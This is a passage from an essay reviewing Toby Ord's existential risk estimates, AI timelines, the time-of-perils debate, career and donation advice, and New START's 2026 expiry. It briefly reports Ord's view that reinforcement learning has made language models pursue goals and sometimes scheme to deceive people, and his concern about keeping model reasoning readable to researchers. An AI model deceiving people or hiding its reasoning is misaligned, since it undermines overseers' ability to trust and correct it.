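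These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's 10%, because the tournament's forecasts were about extinction, which he was careful not to predict. But the disagreement extends to existential catastrophe. In 2024 the institute published a follow-up in which it asked 22 people, picked because they disagreed about AI, how likely such a catastrophe was by 2100. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%.

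It is harder to say whether to defer, partly because the superforecasters have done badly on AI so far. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it that July. This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but it is little evidence of whether people will be able to control it.

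### What Ord has said since

Another user asked for one insight that made Ord more hopeful about aligning a superintelligence and one that made him less hopeful. His 2024 lecture *The Precipice revisited* more or less answers this. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents, which learned to beat any opponent but had no knowledge of human values. By 2024 they were language models. Ord pointed out that these had been trained on something like a trillion words, including a huge amount of fiction in which people do things to one another and others judge them for it. The problem had shifted from teaching a machine about ethics to getting it to be guided by it.

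Language models were also not agents by default, so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. In the 2020 interview he had said he would worry much less about an AI that only answered questions. He also thought that because AI learned from human writing, it might reach human level quickly and then stay there for a while.

Ord found the race between companies discouraging. It had begun among a few fairly cautious laboratories, and in 2023 it drew in Microsoft and Google. Ord feared that these companies understood the dangers less well, and would push the laboratories to release systems early and resist regulation. He saw the new interest from governments as a positive sign. He called the overall picture for AI "mixed" and kept his estimate at one in ten. He said his figures were rounded and none had moved far enough to change.

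A year later 80,000 Hours asked him whether the figure had gone up or down, and he said he wasn't sure. He called the turn to language models a gift, but stressed that nobody had chosen them for safety; they were just the easiest way to build AI. Some of that benefit may already be lost. In a podcast that November, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described how reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the old game-playing systems, had made language models pursue goals and sometimes scheme to deceive people.

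### How AI progress changes the calculation

Ord has become much more specific about when he expects powerful AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gave a median date of 2038 for "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. His 80% range ran from three to 100 years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, he now puts the chance of such AI within a century at about 90%, compared with the 50% he gave in 2020 for something more intelligent than humanity. The two thresholds differ but are close enough to compare.

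If the 50% were 90% and the 20% chance of losing control stayed the same, the risk from AI would be 18%, an illustrative figure that Ord has not given. It would raise his total for all risks from about one in six to about one in four, if the other entries stayed the same and the risks were independent. For the risk from AI to stay at one in ten, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11%. That is possible, given what he has said about language models, but he hasn't said he made that adjustment.

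Progress during 2026 supports the higher figure for arrival. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and called them "alien tools" two months later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Wiblin's list of evidence that AI progress has sped up starts with the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete.

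In July 2026 Ord was still cautious, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He told Wiblin that nobody knows what length of task would amount to general intelligence, and that the biggest gains had come in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. He said AI had not shown it could invent a new branch of mathematics, which would impress him more than proving a hard theorem. AI has since proved much harder theorems, though that isn't quite the test he set.

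This can at most double Ord's original figure, because even if superhuman AI were certain, a 20% chance of losing control would make the risk 20%. The risk otherwise depends on whether people can control such systems. Ord warned Wiblin that if AI began to accelerate its own development, safety research might fall behind, and society might miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise prompt it to act.

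Another unanswered question on Gertler's thread was what good progress on misaligned AI would look like after five years, a period that ended in March 2025. Ord has since welcomed the fact that AI models now do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets researchers read it. He told Wiblin that making this reasoning unreadable to improve performance could be among the most harmful research ever done.

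In the same interview, Ord argued that humanity had established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to create superintelligence, and that the effort to reduce the risk was far too small for its size. He wanted a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it.

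## What Ord advised people to do

Ord's advice starts from the claim that the present period of high existential risk, which he calls the precipice, can't last long. At a one-in-six risk every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries. This period has to end either in a catastrophe or in existential security, his term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the precipice could last only a handful of centuries, which would make it a historical period something like the Renaissance.

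### Is this the hinge of history?

The credence of about three in four that Ord gave in the AMA depends heavily on the starting probability. MacAskill had argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this century is the most influential starts at around one in a million, and that patchy evidence can't easily raise such a small probability to a substantial one.

Ord thought earlier centuries should start with a higher probability of being the most important, because an early event such as extinction can rule out later centuries. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the probability for this century should start closer to one in 20, because about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Someone who was 90% sure of MacAskill's approach and 10% sure of Ord's would still start at about one in 200.

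To raise the probability that this is the hinge from one in 20 to three in four, the evidence has to be 57 times more likely if this is the hinge than if it isn't. If the starting probability is one in a million, the evidence has to be about three million times more likely. Ord based his answer in the AMA on his confidence in the story of the precipice, not on a calculation like this, but few people who start where MacAskill did could end up agreeing with Ord.

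Applied to the whole of human history, Ord's approach also implies that the most influential time has almost certainly passed, which Ord doesn't believe. He suggested that people long ago had too little power to affect the future, so the probability that a given time is the most influential might start low, rise and then fall. But he admitted that the merit of his model had been its simplicity, and that he was now starting to rig it.

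### Does a higher risk make the work more valuable?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that people often shouldn't care more about reducing a large risk than a small one, even though it seems obvious that they should. He used a model that Ord had helped to develop. In its simplest form, every century is equally valuable, the risk is the same in every century, and people can reduce it only in their own century.

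If they cut this century's risk from 20% to 10%, the chance of survival rises by ten percentage points, but later centuries are so dangerous that survivors can expect only about five centuries, counting this one. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% adds only one point, but survivors can expect about 50 centuries. The expected gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain just one century, which is a lot, but not enough to make existential risk overwhelmingly more important than poverty.

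Ord had said much the same to Wiblin and colleagues two years earlier. He even thought his allies might be mistaken to argue for reducing existential risk on the grounds that the risk was high. But he considered the model too simple, and expected that high risk would still be a reason to do the work if the risk is high now and falls later.

Thorstad tested that version too. He assumed a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and a much lower one afterwards, and worked out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The results below are in centuries of human life:

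| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

In this version, a high risk now can strengthen Ord's case, but only if humanity becomes very safe soon. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much when that risk is 20% as when it is 2%. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than a third as much at 20% as at 2%.

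### Can humanity reach existential security?

Ord thinks concern about existential risk can become part of ordinary morality, mainly because the moral arguments are strong and few people have heard them. He cites environmentalism and animal welfare as precedents, since both went from marginal to mainstream within a generation. He told Wiblin and colleagues that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within about ten years of the environmental movement's start.

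Koehler said these examples made her more worried, because plenty of people cared about factory farming and climate change, yet both problems were still getting worse. Ord answered that Britain had cut its coal use to almost nothing and kept raising its standards for farm animals. He also supposed the share of vegetarians had been rising, but his interviewers told him it had stayed flat. He conceded that his examples show only that a cause can enter common morality, not that it will then determine what people do.

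Thorstad objects that Ord never explains how humanity would become wise enough to cut the risk from 20% to 0.1%. Unity is one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to care about 5% of the harm, so uniting such countries would make the problem at most 20 times as important to whoever governs them. But the risk would have to fall 200-fold. As for patience, voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

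Thorstad finds Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument the most promising. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad doubts that the model applies, because consumption drives the risk in it, whereas most of the risk that worries Ord comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, which Ord clearly thinks they don't.

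These objections don't show that the risk will stay high, and Ord's case needs only a reasonable chance that it will fall. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that safe futures account for most of the value even if they are not especially likely, because they last so much longer. On Thorstad's figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay high. That is a strong reason to do the work, though the value is still far below the astronomical figures that some longtermists have in mind.

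Thorstad also set aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under one body able to manage the other risks. That is a large omission, since more than half of Ord's estimate comes from AI, but including it wouldn't clearly help Ord's case. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "long reflection" about what future it wants. Two users questioned this plan on Gertler's thread, and Ord didn't reply to either. One asked whether safety might require locking in something like global policing before that reflection. The other doubted that people would have much left to reflect on once they had built an aligned superintelligence.

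By 2024 Ord thought that the world was still mostly responding to immediate threats, and that the norms and treaties needed for lasting safety would take decades. He was encouraged that the United Nations had begun to treat existential risk as a priority.

### Careers

The AMA didn't include a question about careers, so Ord's advice on them comes mostly from the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. For people in their twenties he went through it by field:

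- **Biology:** the risk from engineered pandemics.
- **Computer science and mathematics:** aligning advanced AI with human values.
- **Philosophy:** existential risk as a whole, which he said only a couple of people in the world were studying full-time, and the ethics of AI alignment.
- **Earth and atmospheric science:** the most extreme possibilities for climate change.
- **Economics:** several of these areas.
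- **Policy:** getting into a position to influence how governments handle the risks, and working closely with academics.

Ord thought that people well into a government career should use the position they had. Someone at a treasury could try to lower the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which officials mark down future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in a century counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Others could work on biosecurity or the diplomacy around it. He also wanted respected people to talk openly about existential risk so that it would seem less outlandish. He added that people whose views others don't respect might do more harm than good by bringing it up.

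This advice is sensible but general. A biologist could learn from it which problem to consider, but very little about which job to take. Wiblin remarked that career choice was supposed to be his own organisation's business.

In a talk about the book, Ord said that people choosing which risk to work on should consider how much progress they could make, how neglected the problem was, how good the particular opportunity was and how well it suited them, as well as how likely the risk was. A gifted climate scientist might therefore do more good working on extreme warming than as a mediocre AI researcher, even though Ord rates the risk from AI 100 times higher.

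Aird asked in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* whether the numbers should change people's plans. Ord's estimates for his two catch-all categories, "other" and unforeseen risks, are both far higher than his estimate for nuclear war. Because nobody can specialise in a risk that no one has thought of, Aird suggested moving some careers and donations towards broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions or researching which problems matter most. He also suggested more work on particular "other" risks, such as dystopias. But he cautioned that Ord's estimates mainly measure how large the problems are and give little information about how many useful jobs exist. He also noted that the book's list of recommendations has nothing specifically on any of the "other" risks.

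### Research

When the interviewer asked what a dozen of the world's best philosophers should study, Ord first suggested the question of which moral issues matter most, including ones nobody has noticed yet. He complained that philosophers tend to pick something people already do, such as lying or spreading fake news, and work out what is wrong with it. He said they seldom ask whether something nobody is doing might matter more.

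His other suggestion was existential risk. Many of the field's key insights take only a sentence or two to explain, so he thought people could find more just by thinking seriously about it. He believed he had found a few himself while writing the book.

Ord said that effective altruists had been "strangely neglectful" of climate change. He said they had looked at the numbers, decided that other problems were bigger and moved on, even though climate campaigners were among the few people who already took permanent losses to humanity's future seriously. But because so many people work on climate change, he wanted effective altruists to concentrate on its neglected extremes. He had seen reports on six degrees of warming but none on anything worse.

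He gave a technical reason for this in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. The data constrained the chance of extreme warming so little that estimates depended almost entirely on the probability distribution a researcher started with. In his 2024 lecture, Ord reported that the United Nations' climate panel had since narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, and now gave a 95% chance that it was below 5°C. In the Forum discussion of the lecture, after a long spell of record heat, one participant suggested that "mixed" might describe the news on climate better than "down".

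### Donations and public conversation

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that donating was one of the main ways for people to help outside their jobs. He suggested giving to organisations that work on existential risk in general, on a single risk, or on a risk factor such as great-power war. He thought donors had neglected risk factors, but he couldn't name the best organisation working to prevent great-power war and said he ought to find out. A user on Gertler's thread had asked whether there was anything concrete to do about great-power conflict yet or whether it was all still research, and Ord didn't answer that question either.

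The case for funding nuclear work soon became stronger. In 2024 Ord said that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the field's money, had pulled out, and that experts were leaving for other careers just as the danger was rising. A donor therefore can't decide where to give from his table alone. His estimate for nuclear war is low, but an extra donation does more good now that the field has lost so much of its funding.

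Ord also asked people to talk about existential risk, but to stop trying to shock their audiences. Effective altruists had often told people that the cause they cared about was less important than another, stranger cause. This gets attention, but Ord thought the time for it had passed and that the argument should sound like something "naturally and deeply true". In the AMA he added that many people are unmoved by talk of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He preferred to offer several arguments for the same conclusion, including one based on what people today owe to the generations who built everything they have.

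He was less sure about symbolic gestures. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a declaration on responsibilities to future generations in 1997, but Koehler hadn't heard of it until she read his book. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who has no binding power and, as far as Ord knew, spent no time on existential risk. He couldn't tell whether such a post was a first step towards something stronger or an excuse for governments to say they had dealt with the problem.

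The second possibility is an example of the crowding out that Ord feared in his own work and had also worried about in the early days of Giving What We Can.

### Which actions help?

One user on Gertler's thread asked whether any actions would *obviously* reduce existential risk. Ord thought several would, but he objected to the standard because someone can nearly always find a sceptical argument. For instance, better shelters against nuclear winter might make leaders more willing to go to war. He thought such side effects usually cancel only part of the benefit, and that people should ask whether an action will probably help on balance.

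The same test can count against a safety measure. Thorstad notes that Ord's book advises against developing ways to deflect asteroids, because someone might use them to steer one towards the Earth. The natural risk of an impact is one in a million, so even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection.

Ord was more cautious about government policy. He told Wiblin and colleagues that bad policy is easy to create, and that people who identify a big problem often rush to the most obvious solution. He therefore kept mostly to safe recommendations. He said that all companies that make DNA to order should check that customers aren't ordering a dangerous pathogen, and that high-security laboratories should be more open about their accidents. He gave the example of a British site where foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking pipe, then escaped again two weeks after the government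 renewed the site's licence.

Ord didn't want people to spend their effort on speeding up or slowing down economic growth. New technology creates most of the risk, but humanity also needs it to survive natural dangers over the very long run, and he didn't know which effect was larger. Either way, he expected work aimed directly at existential risk to achieve much more.

### What happened to his two examples

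Ord's first example of a safe action in the AMA was renewing New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It was due to expire in 2021, and he called the apparent plan to let it lapse "crazy". The two countries extended it that February for five years. Its main limit was 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

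The treaty allowed no further extension and expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and said he wanted a new, better treaty instead. Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer didn't include verification, so neither country could have relied on inspections.

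American officials also want limits on China, which told them in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to discuss nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

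The extension Ord wanted kept the treaty in force for five more years, but the two governments didn't agree on a successor in that time. Losing the treaty could also affect his estimate of the risk from nuclear war. In 2024 Ord explained that one reason he hadn't rated that risk higher was that nobody knew of a way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. He already thought the arsenals would probably grow.

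His other example, which he was still enthusiastic about in 2024, was technology to identify an unknown pathogen in a patient with mysterious symptoms. Metagenomic sequencing does this by reading all the genetic material in a sample and comparing it with databases of known organisms. Laboratories could also use it on waste water or the air in airports. They might spot a new pathogen before anyone felt ill, because the amount of its genetic material would keep doubling from one sample to the next. Unlike much biological research, the technology is of little use to an attacker.

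Ord believed that if China had had this technology in 2019, it would have recognised a relative of SARS and probably acted quickly. That assumes governments respond well to warnings, and the rest of his lecture gives reasons to doubt this. He said the response to Covid quickly became polarised, and that spending against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in America. He had also added a recommendation for cleaner indoor air, using better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which would protect people even if officials were slow to notice an outbreak.

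### Has he changed his mind about slowing AI?

In the AMA, Ord said that trying to slow technology down would be a "real waste" of the few people who care about existential risk, because almost nobody wanted it and it would be very hard to achieve. By 2024 he was at least considering limits on AI. He suggested that governments might outlaw advanced AI agents while still allowing systems that don't act on their own, and he feared that competition would make it harder for laboratories to "pull the emergency brake". In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence.

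The two positions are compatible, since he had been talking about technology and growth in general, and a moratorium would not affect most of either. But a moratorium would be very hard to achieve, and in 2020 he had treated that kind of difficulty as a reason for people to work on something else.
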